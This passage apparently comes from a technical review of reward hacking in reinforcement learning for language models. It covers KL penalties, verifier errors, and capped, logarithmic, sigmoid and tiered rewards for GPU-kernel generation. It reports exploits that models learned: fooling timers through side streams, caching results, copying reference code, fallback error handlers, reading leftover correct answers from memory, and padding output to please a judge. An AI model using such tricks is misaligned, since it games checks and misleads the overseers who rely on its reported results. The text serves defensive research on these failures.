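If the extreme rewards come from errors, a policy like this one has a huge measured reward but a true reward no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. But they also prove that if true reward and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit.

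If a verifier's rewards are capped at 1, the catastrophe cannot occur, because the model has no extreme rewards to pursue. The hopeful theorem does not apply either, because true reward is also capped at 1 and the error depends on it. A false positive can only happen when the true reward is 0. On the hard prompt, weakening the penalty raises the true reward to about 1% and no further.

Dependent errors may also explain the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models that seemed to have light tails, so they suspect that pursuing high-error responses also made the responses worse.

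### How training departs from the optimum

The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches that optimum. In practice, training stops early, often uses little or no KL penalty, and adjusts one set of weights for all prompts.

Rad and colleagues add a KL penalty to their equation for *p*, the probability of a wrong response under a verifier with random errors:

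d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)² − β *p*(1 − *p*) [ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*<sub>ref</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>ref</sub>))]

The new term pulls the log-odds of a wrong response back toward their value in the reference model. Training settles where this pull balances the push from the reward. If *J* is positive, *p* ends up between 0 and *p*<sub>ref</sub>. If *J* is zero, *p* returns to *p*<sub>ref</sub>, and if *J* is negative, *p* ends up between *p*<sub>ref</sub> and 1.

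For example, consider the case when 75% of the reference model's responses are wrong and η is ten times β. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, the share of wrong responses settles at about 19% instead of falling to zero. If it accepts 50% of correct responses and 60% of wrong ones, the share settles at about 80% instead of rising to 100%. The penalty prevents a complete collapse but also keeps the model from reaching full accuracy. Rad and colleagues recommend it for stability but warn that it cannot make up for a misleading verifier. They set β to zero in their experiments, so they did not test these predicted shares.

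Without a penalty, two equally rewarded responses don't keep their original odds, even if training covers only one prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show that the logarithm of their odds changes at a rate proportional to

(π<sub>1</sub> − π<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *V*)

where π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> are the two probabilities and *V* is the share of all responses that pass. The more common response pulls further ahead. On the hard prompt, this would widen the exploit's lead beyond 100 to 1.

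Training on many prompts adds a stronger effect. Because the prompts share one set of weights, rewarding an answer to one question can make the model more likely to give the same answer to others. To measure this, Li and colleagues trained a tiny language model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The model could answer only with one of 100 two-digit strings, so they could compute every response's probability exactly.

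The verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer for each problem. In one version each problem had its own wrong answer, and in the other all 64 shared the same one. The false-positive rate, counted over all possible wrong answers, was the same in both versions. At the start, about 13% of the accepted responses to an average problem were wrong, and this share would be the same at the KL optimum.

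Training without a KL penalty raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The table shows the average change in percentage points over ten runs with each training method. Adam is the usual algorithm for updating a model's weights, and plain gradient ascent is a simpler alternative.

| Training method | Each wrong answer accepted on one problem | Same wrong answer accepted on all problems |
|---|---|---|
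| KL optimum (theory) | 0 | 0 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −10.3 | +66.3 |
| Plain gradient ascent | −7.7 | +86.7 |

With plain gradient ascent, true accuracy reached 92.6% when each problem had its own wrong answer and fell to zero when all problems shared the same wrong answer. The small increase in the second row is not reliable, because one run with a very high rate of wrong answers raised the average and only half of the runs showed any increase.

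A simplified calculation explains the pattern. If the model passes with probability *V*, an accepted response has an advantage of 1 − *V* before any division by the standard deviation, and a rejected one has −*V*. Suppose a share *u* of the prompts accept a wrong answer, and the model is equally likely to give it on every prompt. The average push on that answer is then

*u*(1 − *V*) − (1 − *u*)*V* = *u* − *V*

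An answer that passes on every prompt has *u* = 1, so the push is positive until the model passes every time. An answer that passes on one prompt in 64 gets a negative push once the pass rate exceeds 1.6%, because training penalizes it on the other 63. An answer that passes on half the prompts could become more common early in training and then decline as the pass rate rises.

In a real model, prompts influence one another to different degrees and have different error rates. Even after adjusting for both, the calculation correctly predicted the direction of the influence from other prompts in only 70% of the cases that Li and colleagues measured. Another experiment gave stronger evidence that shared weights matter. When each prompt had its own copy of the model, the share of accepted responses that were wrong fell by 9.0 percentage points even when every prompt accepted the same wrong answer,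 and true accuracy reached 95.9%.

A KL penalty canceled the helpful effect as well as the harmful one. When each problem had its own wrong answer, setting β = 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level, as the theory predicts, and true accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. A penalty that preserves the starting model's mix of accepted responses is useful only if training would otherwise worsen that mix.

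The same effect determines which verifier errors are most worth fixing. Li and colleagues prepared a model with both kinds of wrong answer and compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of errors. True accuracy was 98.7% when they removed the answer accepted everywhere and 90.9% when they removed the separate answers. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

Li and colleagues suggest that the number of prompts on which an exploit works may explain why cheating grew in Countdown-Code but false positives did not in Zhang's experiments. They have not tested this idea on full-sized language models. In their small model, even answers accepted on only one problem became more common at very high learning rates, so an exploit that works on few prompts will not always fade.

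### Trained models with and without a penalty

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared training with and without a KL penalty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and scored correctness in two ways. In the first, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In the second, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct read the problem, the response and the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. Both methods also rewarded responses for following the required format.

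They also tested an alternative called gradient regularization, which subtracts a charge for steepness from the objective:

average reward − γ‖∇*J*‖²

Here *J* is the average reward (not Youden's index), ∇*J* is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is based on the idea that exploits often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change in the model would lose much of the reward. To estimate the penalty's effect, the method computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two.

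The table gives accuracy on new problems, as a percentage. The figures for the smaller model are averages of three runs.

| Method | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

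With the program as verifier, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by 7.9 points and made little difference to the larger model's. With the judge as verifier, the penalty kept the larger model from collapsing. When the smaller model was trained without the penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy peaked early, and the model learned to raise its scores by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

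When the judge scored the answers, the penalty helped the larger model far more than the smaller one. This fits the comparison between the easy and hard prompts. The larger starting model already solved 37.5% of the problems and the smaller one only 3.0%, so staying close to the starting model preserved many more honest solutions for the larger model. The comparison between the two models is only suggestive, because the larger model's figures appear to come from single runs. The researchers also took β = 0.05 from other experiments without tuning it, so a different value might have given better results.

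Gradient regularization did best in all four columns without tying the policy to its starting point, but it still relies on the verifier's scores. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could encourage an exploit whose reward barely changes when the model changes slightly. An exploit that passes regardless of how the model words the rest of its response might fit that description. They did not see this happen in their experiments, and their theory covers continuous actions rather than text.

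### Why some training recipes drop the penalty

The open model families GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, both released in 2025, were trained without the KL penalty, while Kimi K2, released the same year, was trained with it. Ackermann and colleagues report that developers who drop the penalty want the model to move further from its starting point. This is the right priority if the verifier is accurate and the problems are hard, because the penalty then mainly holds back correct solutions that the starting model rarely finds. Dropping it also avoids running the reference model on every response. Random verifier errors are a poor reason to keep the penalty, since they mostly slow learning.

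Developers who keep the penalty on distance from the starting model usually want stable training. There is a stronger reason to keep it when a judging model or a reward model supplies the score, as the collapse to 1.9% shows, but a small penalty may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues' model was trained with a small penalty and still learned to answer with empty phrases.

Reference resets are a compromise in which the trainer replaces the reference model with the current policy every few hundred steps. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not how far it moves in total. Researchers introduced resets for long training runs, in which the penalty can otherwise grow until it outweighs the reward.

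If each stage reaches its optimum, the formula shows what resets do. Every stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(*r*/β) again, so after *k* stages the policy is

π<sub>*k*</sub>(*y*) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) exp(*kr*/β)

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the original reference model. This is the optimum for a single stage with β divided by *k*. On the hard prompt with β = 0.2, the policy exploits the verifier 1.5% of the time after the first stage, 68% after the second and 98.7% after the third. Resets therefore turn the limit on an exploit into a delay.

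Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless found that resets can improve true quality. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a stronger reward model. Pythia 1B's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with an ordinary KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. Two other models improved by 7.9 and 16.1 points, and a fourth lost half a point. For Pythia 1B, lowering β from the start or in stages did not improve quality as much as resets, although all three methods have the same optimum under the formula. The researchers think long stages guide training toward flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. They tested resets on summaries and general instructions, but not on tasks with verifiable answers.

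## Capping scores that have no natural maximum

Some verifiers return a number with no upper limit, such as a program's speedup over a reference version, instead of a pass or a fail. An exploit can then score a hundred times as high as any legitimate solution. Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy tails suggests that a KL penalty alone is weak protection against such exploits.

A cap removes the extra reward an exploit gets for scoring above the best honest solutions. It also restores the difference in reward between good and mediocre honest solutions, which an extreme score can wipe out. But an exploit that reaches the cap still earns as much reward as the best honest solutions.

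### Speed as a reward

The main example is writing GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. The model receives a calculation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must produce a faster version, often in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The verifier checks that the two versions give nearly the same output, times both and computes the speedup:

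*S* = *T*<sub>reference</sub> / *T*<sub>new</sub>

A kernel that takes half as long as the reference has a speedup of 2. Many researchers test their models on KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model with speedup as the reward, and it learned to fool the timer. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, and KernelBench timed only the main one. In the first version of the system, 82 of the 250 kernels moved work to other streams. The reported overall speedup was 18-fold, although the calculations ran no faster. The researchers then made the timer wait for every stream to finish.

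Verifiers run a kernel many times to get a stable measurement, and another trick exploits this. The kernel does the calculation once, saves the result and returns it in later runs. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) and *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, both report that agents did this.

Legitimate speedups are usually modest but occasionally huge. With the repaired timer, CUDA-L1's kernels had a median speedup of 1.42, an average of 3.12 and a maximum of 120. In one task, the reference code did a full matrix multiplication of a diagonal matrix by another matrix, which only scales each row of the other matrix by a single number. The model's version did just the scaling and ran 64 times as fast. So a very large speedup is suspicious but doesn't prove cheating.

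### One exploit among eight kernels

Suppose a model writes eight kernels for one task. Seven have genuine speedups of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5. The eighth exploits the timer and scores 150. The average score is then 19.9 and the standard deviation is 49.2. Capping scores at 1.5 reduces the average to 1.31 and the standard deviation to 0.18. The table gives the group-relative advantages.

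| Speedup | Advantage without a cap | Advantage with a cap of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.38 | −1.70 |
| 1.1 | −0.38 | −1.16 |
| 1.2 | −0.38 | −0.61 |
| 1.3 | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| 1.4 | −0.38 | +0.48 |
| 1.5 (two kernels) | −0.37 | +1.02 |
| 150 (exploit) | +2.65 | +1.02 |

Without a cap, the update discourages all seven honest kernels almost equally, so the model learns almost nothing about which were faster. The cap restores that information, and the update then rewards the fastest honest kernels.

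The exploit's advantage of 2.65 is about as large as it can get, because dividing by the standard deviation already limits outliers. Suppose one response in a group of *G* earns a reward *x* and the others earn roughly nothing. The average is *x*/*G* and the standard deviation is *x*√(*G* − 1)/*G*, so the outlier's advantage is

(*x* − *x*/*G*) / (*x*√(*G* − 1)/*G*) = √(*G* − 1)

The reward *x* cancels out, so the limit in a group of eight is √7 ≈ 2.65. A false speedup of 15,000 would gain no more than one of 150, and even a false speedup of 3 would get +2.54 in this group. Under GRPO, the size of the false score therefore hardly matters once it is well above the honest ones.

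Training methods that skip the division have no such limit. In the same group, the exploit's advantage would be about +130 without a cap and +0.19 with one. A cap matters more for these methods because without it one faulty measurement can dominate a batch.

With the cap, honest work can at best tie the exploit at 1.5, and the seven honest kernels average only 1.29. In the simplified growth equation from earlier, the cap reduces the exploit's lead over honest work from 3.02 to 1.17 standard deviations, so the exploit initially spreads about 39% as fast as it would without the cap. The exploit keeps a lead until the model's honest kernels reliably reach the cap and receive the same reward.

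### Clipping a standardized reward

Li, Wang and colleagues used a cap of 1.5 too, but in a different place. They call the method reward smoothing:

*r*<sub>smooth</sub> = clip((*r* − μ)/σ, −1.5, 1.5)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward distribution, and clip replaces any value outside the two bounds with the nearer bound. The researchers chose 1.5 because they regard a 1.5-fold speedup over PyTorch as a significant gain. But the formula applies this bound to the standardized reward, so the cap is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, not a 1.5-fold speedup.

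GRPO standardizes the rewards again within each group, so the clipping has no effect if μ and σ come from the group of eight. Smoothing lowers the exploit from 2.65 to 1.5 and leaves the honest kernels near −0.38. One response still scores far above seven nearly equal ones, so the second standardization puts the exploit back at +2.65.

If μ and σ come from a longer record of rewards, the formula does cap the speedup at μ + 1.5σ. With a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the cap is 1.6. But exploits in the record raise the cap. If 1% of the recorded speedups were false scores of 150, it would be about 25. A fixed cap on the raw speedup avoids both problems.

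Li, Wang and colleagues combined smoothing with other defenses and did not test it separately. They used another GPU to retest any speedup above 3, and accepted the speedup only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. When a reward jumped, a second model checked the code for cheating, using the three most similar known exploits as examples.

### Caps, logarithms, levels and sigmoids

The simplest method is a hard cap on the speedup. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, give an incorrect kernel 0 and a correct one

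*r* = 1 + min(*S*, 3)

They chose 3 because language models rarely achieve larger speedups on these tasks, so most scores above it are likely to be measurement errors.

A logarithm compresses large values before the cap applies. Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, reward the speed of a correct program with

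*r*<sub>speed</sub> = clip(log<sub>2</sub> *S*, −0.5, 4)

Each doubling of speed adds 1 to the speed term. The upper bound of 4 corresponds to a 16-fold speedup, and the lower bound of −0.5 to a program that runs at about 71% of the reference's speed. The bounds are meant to keep extreme measurements from dominating training. They apply only to the speed term. The full reward also includes penalties for errors and unstable timing, and a score from a small network that evaluates features of the code, such as how it accesses memory.

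Reward levels go further and discard the exact speedup. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, compare each kernel with ordinary PyTorch and with torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimizer:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incorrect output | −1 |
| Correct, but not more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch | 1 |
| More than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch only | 2 |
| More than 5% faster than both | 3 |

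"Faster" here means the kernel's running time is shorter by that percentage. The 5% margin keeps small timing errors from raising a kernel's level.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that flattens out gradually instead of stopping at a hard limit. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, give incorrect kernels 0 and correct ones

*r* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 + *S* − 1.8)))

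where *S* is the speedup over torch.compile's default settings. A correct kernel that is extremely slow earns about 0.31, one that matches the baseline earns 0.55, and one that is three times as fast earns 0.90. No kernel can earn more than 1. The number 1.8 shifts the curve, and a larger shift would make more of the reward depend on speed.

The next table applies each formula to the group of eight. For the reward levels, it assumes torch.compile is 1.25 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. The last row shows what happens if the verifier detects the exploit and scores it 0.

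| Reward | Honest kernel at 1.0 | Honest kernel at 1.5 | Exploit at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | −0.38 | −0.37 | +2.65 |
| Clipped logarithm, up to 16-fold | −0.66 | −0.18 | +2.61 |
| Cap at 3 | −0.85 | 0.00 | +2.54 |
| Sigmoid with a shift of 1.8 | −0.88 | +0.02 | +2.52 |
| Cap at 1.5 | −1.70 | +1.02 | +1.02 |
| Reward levels | −1.98 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Raw speedup, exploit rejected | −0.27 | +0.82 | −2.46 |

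The position of the upper limit matters more than the shape of the curve. The logarithm, the sigmoid and the cap at 3 all reach their maximum well above this group's honest speedups, so the exploit keeps nearly all of its advantage, although they separate the honest kernels from one another better than the raw speedup does. Only the cap at 1.5 and the reward levels reduce the exploit's reward to that of the best honest kernels.

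A limit of 16 makes more sense where genuine speedups are larger. In one of their two tasks, Mahmud and colleagues asked for GPU versions of serial CPU programs, and their trained model achieved an average speedup of about 11×.

### Evidence from training

Dai and colleagues provide the clearest comparison. They trained the same large model once with the reward levels and once with the raw speedup over torch.compile as the reward. They trained it as an agent that could test and revise each kernel over many turns, then evaluated it on the 250 KernelBench tasks. The averages below are geometric means over correct kernels.

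| Measure | Raw speedup | Reward levels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct kernels | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than ordinary PyTorch | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than torch.compile | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Average speedup over ordinary PyTorch | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| Average speedup over torch.compile | 1.25 | 2.11 |

Correctness hardly changed, but training with the levels produced much faster kernels. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to outliers and to easy tasks, where large speedups are common and can dominate training. Easy tasks are a more serious problem for their algorithm than for GRPO, which compares each response only with others for the same task.

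The levels also filter out timing noise and set a target for each task, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the upper limit. It also does not measure how well the levels deter exploits, because both versions of the model trained in an environment that protected the test scripts, blocked calls to ready-made PyTorch functions and checked each kernel on five random inputs.

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested a cap of 3 without their check for cheating, and progress stopped after about 50 training steps, so the cap was evidently not enough by itself. Some of their model's responses contained a kernel but never ran it, or skipped the real calculation in one of the software's two operating modes. The check records which kernels run and marks a response as incorrect if none do. With the check on, the share of cheating responses from their 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 20% to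 about 3% on the middle level of KernelBench.

The sigmoid result is harder to interpret because Tehrani and colleagues did not compare it with an uncapped reward. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, but average speed rose only from 0.73 to 0.81 times that of torch.compile. They expected the small gain in speed, partly because the shift of 1.8 puts more weight on correctness and partly because the trained model solved harder problems, where speedups are smaller. They also had to screen for six kinds of cheating, such as calling the PyTorch operation and passing its output through a kernel that only copies it. A cap does not affect this kind of trick when its score is within the normal range.

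Learned preference models also produce scores with no natural maximum. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method for bounding them, which applies a sigmoid to the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score. The method reduced reward hacking in the paper's experiments, though the benefit was smaller with GRPO than with algorithms that train a separate network to predict rewards.

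### What a cap costs and where to put it

A cap gives all speedups above it the same reward. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, reward speed with 0.375(log<sub>2</sub> *S*)², capped at 1.5, which a kernel reaches at a speedup of 4. Two of their example kernels had speedups of 5.18 and 9.13, and both earned the maximum total reward of 2.9. If every kernel in a group is above the cap, the model learns nothing from that task, even if one kernel is twice as fast as another.

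Capping may lose little in practice. Liu, Huang and colleagues report that their training was not very sensitive to the cap, which mainly limited noisy measurements above 15 late in training. Dai and colleagues' model wrote kernels that averaged 2.11 times the speed of torch.compile, although any kernel more than 5% faster earned the top reward. Techniques that get a kernel past a threshold often make it much faster than the threshold requires.

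A poorly shaped reward below the cap can also limit a model's progress. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that their model often wrote a kernel for one trivial step of a calculation and left the rest to PyTorch. In one case, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time. Such a response is correct and about as fast as the reference, so it earns about 2 out of 4. Raising the cap would not reduce the incentive to write such responses. The researchers instead added a reward for the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels and discarded many samples with a low share. The proportion of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference had stopped improving after about 100 steps, but it rose substantially after these changes.

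The range of honest scores differs so much between tasks that a single cap will be too high for some and too low for others. A cap of 1.5 suits the group of eight, but under it the 64-fold matrix shortcut earns no more than a routine improvement. Dai and colleagues' levels adapt to each task because they are set relative to torch.compile's speed on it.

A cap can also be based on the hardware's limits. A roofline calculation uses a processor's peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to find the shortest time a task could take. Suppose a kernel must move 2 gigabytes of data through memory that carries 2,000 gigabytes a second. It needs at least 1 millisecond, so if the reference takes 3 milliseconds, no legitimate version can have a speedup above 3. The calculation must use the least work the task requires, because using the work done by the reference could rule out valid shortcuts such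 as the one for the diagonal matrix.

A designer can reject impossible scores instead of capping them. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up code, flags speedups that the hardware cannot deliver. It also scans the source code, and people inspect every flagged submission by hand. Together, the two kinds of check flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions. *MusaCoder* (2026), a system for training models to write GPU kernels, caps the bonus for speed but treats an abnormally large speedup as a failure, with a reward of −1.

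Rejection can remove the incentive to exploit the timer. In the group of eight, it changes the exploit's advantage from the highest to the lowest. The threshold must be higher than any speedup a legitimate kernel could achieve, or the model will learn to avoid writing its fastest kernels. A model could still gain reward from a false speedup just below the threshold, so it is still useful to cap the scores that pass.

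## Why a cap fails when the exploit already earns full marks

A cap on speedups removes the part of an exploit's score that exceeds what honest work earns. But many exploits earn the same pass, or the same ordinary score, as an honest solution, so a cap low enough to affect them also lowers the reward for honest work.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed capping among ten possible defenses against reward hacking. Their running example is an office robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, which it can do by cleaning the office or by closing its eyes. They point out that a cap can stop strategies with a small chance of an enormous reward, but can't stop the robot from closing its eyes. The robot sees no mess in either case, so both strategies earn the maximum reward.

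Suppose honest work reliably scores 1. One exploit scores 1,000 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise, so it averages 10. A cap of 1 cuts its average to 0.01, far below the score for honest work. Another exploit scores 1 every time. A cap of 1 leaves its reward unchanged, and a cap of 0.5 reduces the reward for both the exploit and honest work to 0.5.

### Capping a pass-or-fail reward

A cap *c* between 0 and 1 turns rewards of 0 and 1 into 0 and *c*. The group's average *m* becomes *cm* and its standard deviation *s* becomes *cs*, so the group-relative advantage is

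(*cr* − *cm*) / (*cs*) = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

The cap cancels out. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves the general rule that multiplying rewards by a positive number and adding a constant leaves standardized advantages unchanged. *SetGRPO* (2026) checked the rule on fixed groups of responses and found no systematic change in the updates. For pass-or-fail rewards, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) writes the advantages in terms of the share of responses that pass, *v*:

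pass: √((1 − *v*)/*v*)  fail: −√(*v*/(1 − *v*))

The size of the reward does not appear in either formula, but the constant ε in GRPO's denominator makes the cancellation slightly inexact. With ε = 0.0001, a cap of 0.5 changes the advantages in the earlier group of eight by about 0.02%.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by *s*. The cap therefore changes the advantage from *r* − *m* to *c*(*r* − *m*), which multiplies the size of each update by *c* and leaves its direction the same. The table applies a cap of 0.5 to the group of eight.

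| Responses | Reward with cap | GRPO, with or without cap | Dr. GRPO without cap | Dr. GRPO with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest solutions | 0.5 | +1.29 | +0.625 | +0.313 |
| 1 exploit | 0.5 | +1.29 | +0.625 | +0.313 |
| 5 failed attempts | 0 | −0.77 | −0.375 | −0.188 |

With plain gradient ascent, halving the updates doubles the time training takes to reach the same point. Adam mostly removes this delay because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

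By the earlier formula for the optimal policy, a cap of *c* has the same effect as raising β to β/*c* when there is a KL penalty and no standardization. The cap makes every passing response less likely but doesn't change their odds relative to one another.

With standardized advantages, the cap cancels out before the KL penalty is applied, so it doesn't even strengthen the penalty relative to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the best policy for each round of GRPO with a KL penalty. That policy multiplies the reference probability of every passing response by one factor and that of every failing response by another, then rescales. Both factors depend on the previous round's pass rate and on fixed training settings, but not on how a response passed. Shrinking the advantages after standardization would strengthen the penalty, because the KL term would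 stay the same size, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes, but it would still treat all passing responses alike.

### Other increasing transformations

A cap is one of many transformations, including logarithms, sigmoids and reward levels, that never give a higher score a lower reward. If an exploit scores at least as high as an honest solution, its reward after any such transformation is also at least as high. The transformation can shrink or close the gap between them but cannot reverse it.

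For a verdict *r* that is either 0 or 1, any transformation *f* amounts to

*f*(*r*) = *f*(0) + (*f*(1) − *f*(0)) × *r*

This is a constant plus a multiple of the original reward, so GRPO's advantages stay the same as long as a pass still earns more than a fail.

A transformation can do more when scores take more than two values, because it can compress some gaps more than others. But standardization undoes part of the compression. In a group of two, it keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. In an example from *ViRA* (2026), eleven of twelve responses tie and the other earns slightly less. That response gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the difference. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1. Shrinking an exploit's lead to almost nothing may therefore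 have little effect if no larger gap remains in the group.

A transformation can reverse the order of two *average* rewards, as the cap did for the exploit that scored 1,000 once in a hundred tries. It can't if, for every possible score, the exploit is at least as likely as an honest attempt to reach that score or higher. An exploit that always earns full marks meets this condition.

Switching to a different training algorithm has the same limit. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with pass-or-fail rewards, several popular algorithms maximize an increasing function of the probability *v* of passing a prompt. The function is *v* itself for REINFORCE, close to log *v* for rejection sampling (which trains only on the responses that pass), and close to 2 arcsin √*v* for GRPO. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) adds another algorithm to the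 family. If the model is flexible enough, all of these functions are highest when the model always passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* similarly points out that expected reward depends on how often the verifier accepts a response, not on how many of the accepted responses are correct.

The choice of algorithm does affect how much weight each prompt gets. The slope of GRPO's function is 1/√(*v*(1 − *v*)), where *v* is the pass rate. This is about 10 at a pass rate of 1% and 2 at 50%, so GRPO gives the harder prompt five times as much weight relative to the easier one as REINFORCE does. If the few passes on the harder prompt come from an exploit, GRPO gives the extra weight to that exploit.

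### How training chooses between tied responses

When an exploit and an honest solution earn the same reward, which one spreads depends partly on how common each was at the start. A KL penalty tends to preserve their original odds, while training on a single prompt without a penalty increases the more common response's lead.

Training can also reinforce only the responses a model samples. Suppose the model solves a prompt honestly once in 10,000 samples and produces an exploit once in 100. With groups of eight, an honest solution appears in about one group in 1,250, and the exploit in about one in 13. When the exploit is the only pass in its group, its advantage is +2.65 at any cap.

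Some shortcuts are easy to find because the task has few possible answers. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) gives true-or-false and multiple-choice questions as examples. A guess at a true-or-false question is right about half the time, and the verifier is correct to accept those guesses. If the model's reasoning leads to the right answer less than half the time, guessing earns more on average, whatever the reward for a right answer.

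GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, which Liu, Chen and colleagues identify as a bias toward short correct answers and long wrong ones. This favors an exploit that replaces a long derivation with one line. In the group of eight, a 50-token exploit and a 500-token honest solution would have the same advantage, 1.29, but the exploit would get a push of 1.29/50 ≈ 0.026 per token and the honest solution 0.0026. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation.

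The largest difference between an exploit and an honest attempt is often reliability. Suppose an exploit always passes and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. With a cap of *c*, the exploit averages *c* and honest attempts average 0.3*c*, so the exploit earns more than three times as much at every cap. If the model uses the exploit in 10% of its responses, the overall pass rate is 37%. Under GRPO, the average advantage is then about +1.30 for the exploit and −0.14 for honest attempts. Honest solutions that pass also get +1.30, so the model may still learn to solve the problem, but the exploit has the higher average reward until honest attempts always pass.

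Long tasks widen this difference. If each step of an honest solution succeeds 80% of the time, a five-step solution succeeds only 33% of the time. An exploit that skips to the end avoids this accumulated risk. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested frontier models on chains of tool-using tasks and found that exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, moderately more common in chains of three or four, and much more common at five. The accumulated risk of honest solutions may help explain this pattern.

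### Exploits with ordinary scores

GPU kernels provide clear examples of exploits that don't need an extreme score. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write CUDA kernels and gave each correct one a score of

0.3 + speedup

Incorrect kernels scored 0. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch reference code it was supposed to replace. Copied code gave the right output at exactly the reference's speed, so it scored 1.3. Sometimes the model wrote a faulty kernel and wrapped it in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch. In other cases it defined its solution as an extension of the reference program and added nothing.

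A score of 1.3 is ordinary for a good kernel but far above what a weak model can earn without cheating. Even QwQ-32B, the stronger model that the researchers switched to, did poorly before training. It had eight turns to write and improve each kernel, and its best kernels averaged only 0.08 times the reference's speed, with complete failures counted as zero. A copy of the reference would have scored 1.0 on the same measure.

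Another team capped speedup at 3, but that cap would not affect a copy of the reference, whose speedup is about 1. Only a cap below 1 would lower the copy's reward. Even then, the copy would tie for the highest score, and the model would earn nothing extra for beating the reference, which is the purpose of the task.

Baronio and colleagues partly blame standardization. When a model can't write a correct kernel, the copies are the only responses with a positive reward, so the update reinforces them strongly. In their single-turn training, they sampled 16 responses per task. If a single copy is the only response in the group to earn a reward, its advantage is √15 ≈ 3.87, whether it scores 1.3 or 0.13.

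The researchers responded with a stronger starting model and stricter checks. A response scored 0 if it used PyTorch's ready-made neural-network functions or contained either an error handler or the Python keyword `pass`, which the empty extensions relied on. On tasks that combined several operations, QwQ-32B still wrote kernels only for the trivial ones, as Liu, Xu and colleagues' model had, so the researchers banned PyTorch's functional operators altogether.

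They also repaired the test program, which had run the reference first. The new kernel could then receive the same block of memory with the correct answers still in it, so a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass. They closed the loophole by running the new kernel first.

Tehrani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5 with a bounded sigmoid reward but still had to deal with six kinds of exploit. Their first defense was a program that starts at the solution's entry point, follows every name the code refers to, and gives a reward of 0 if it never reaches a custom kernel. The last column of the table follows from how that check works.

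| Exploit | What the code does | Reaches a custom kernel? |
|---|---|---|
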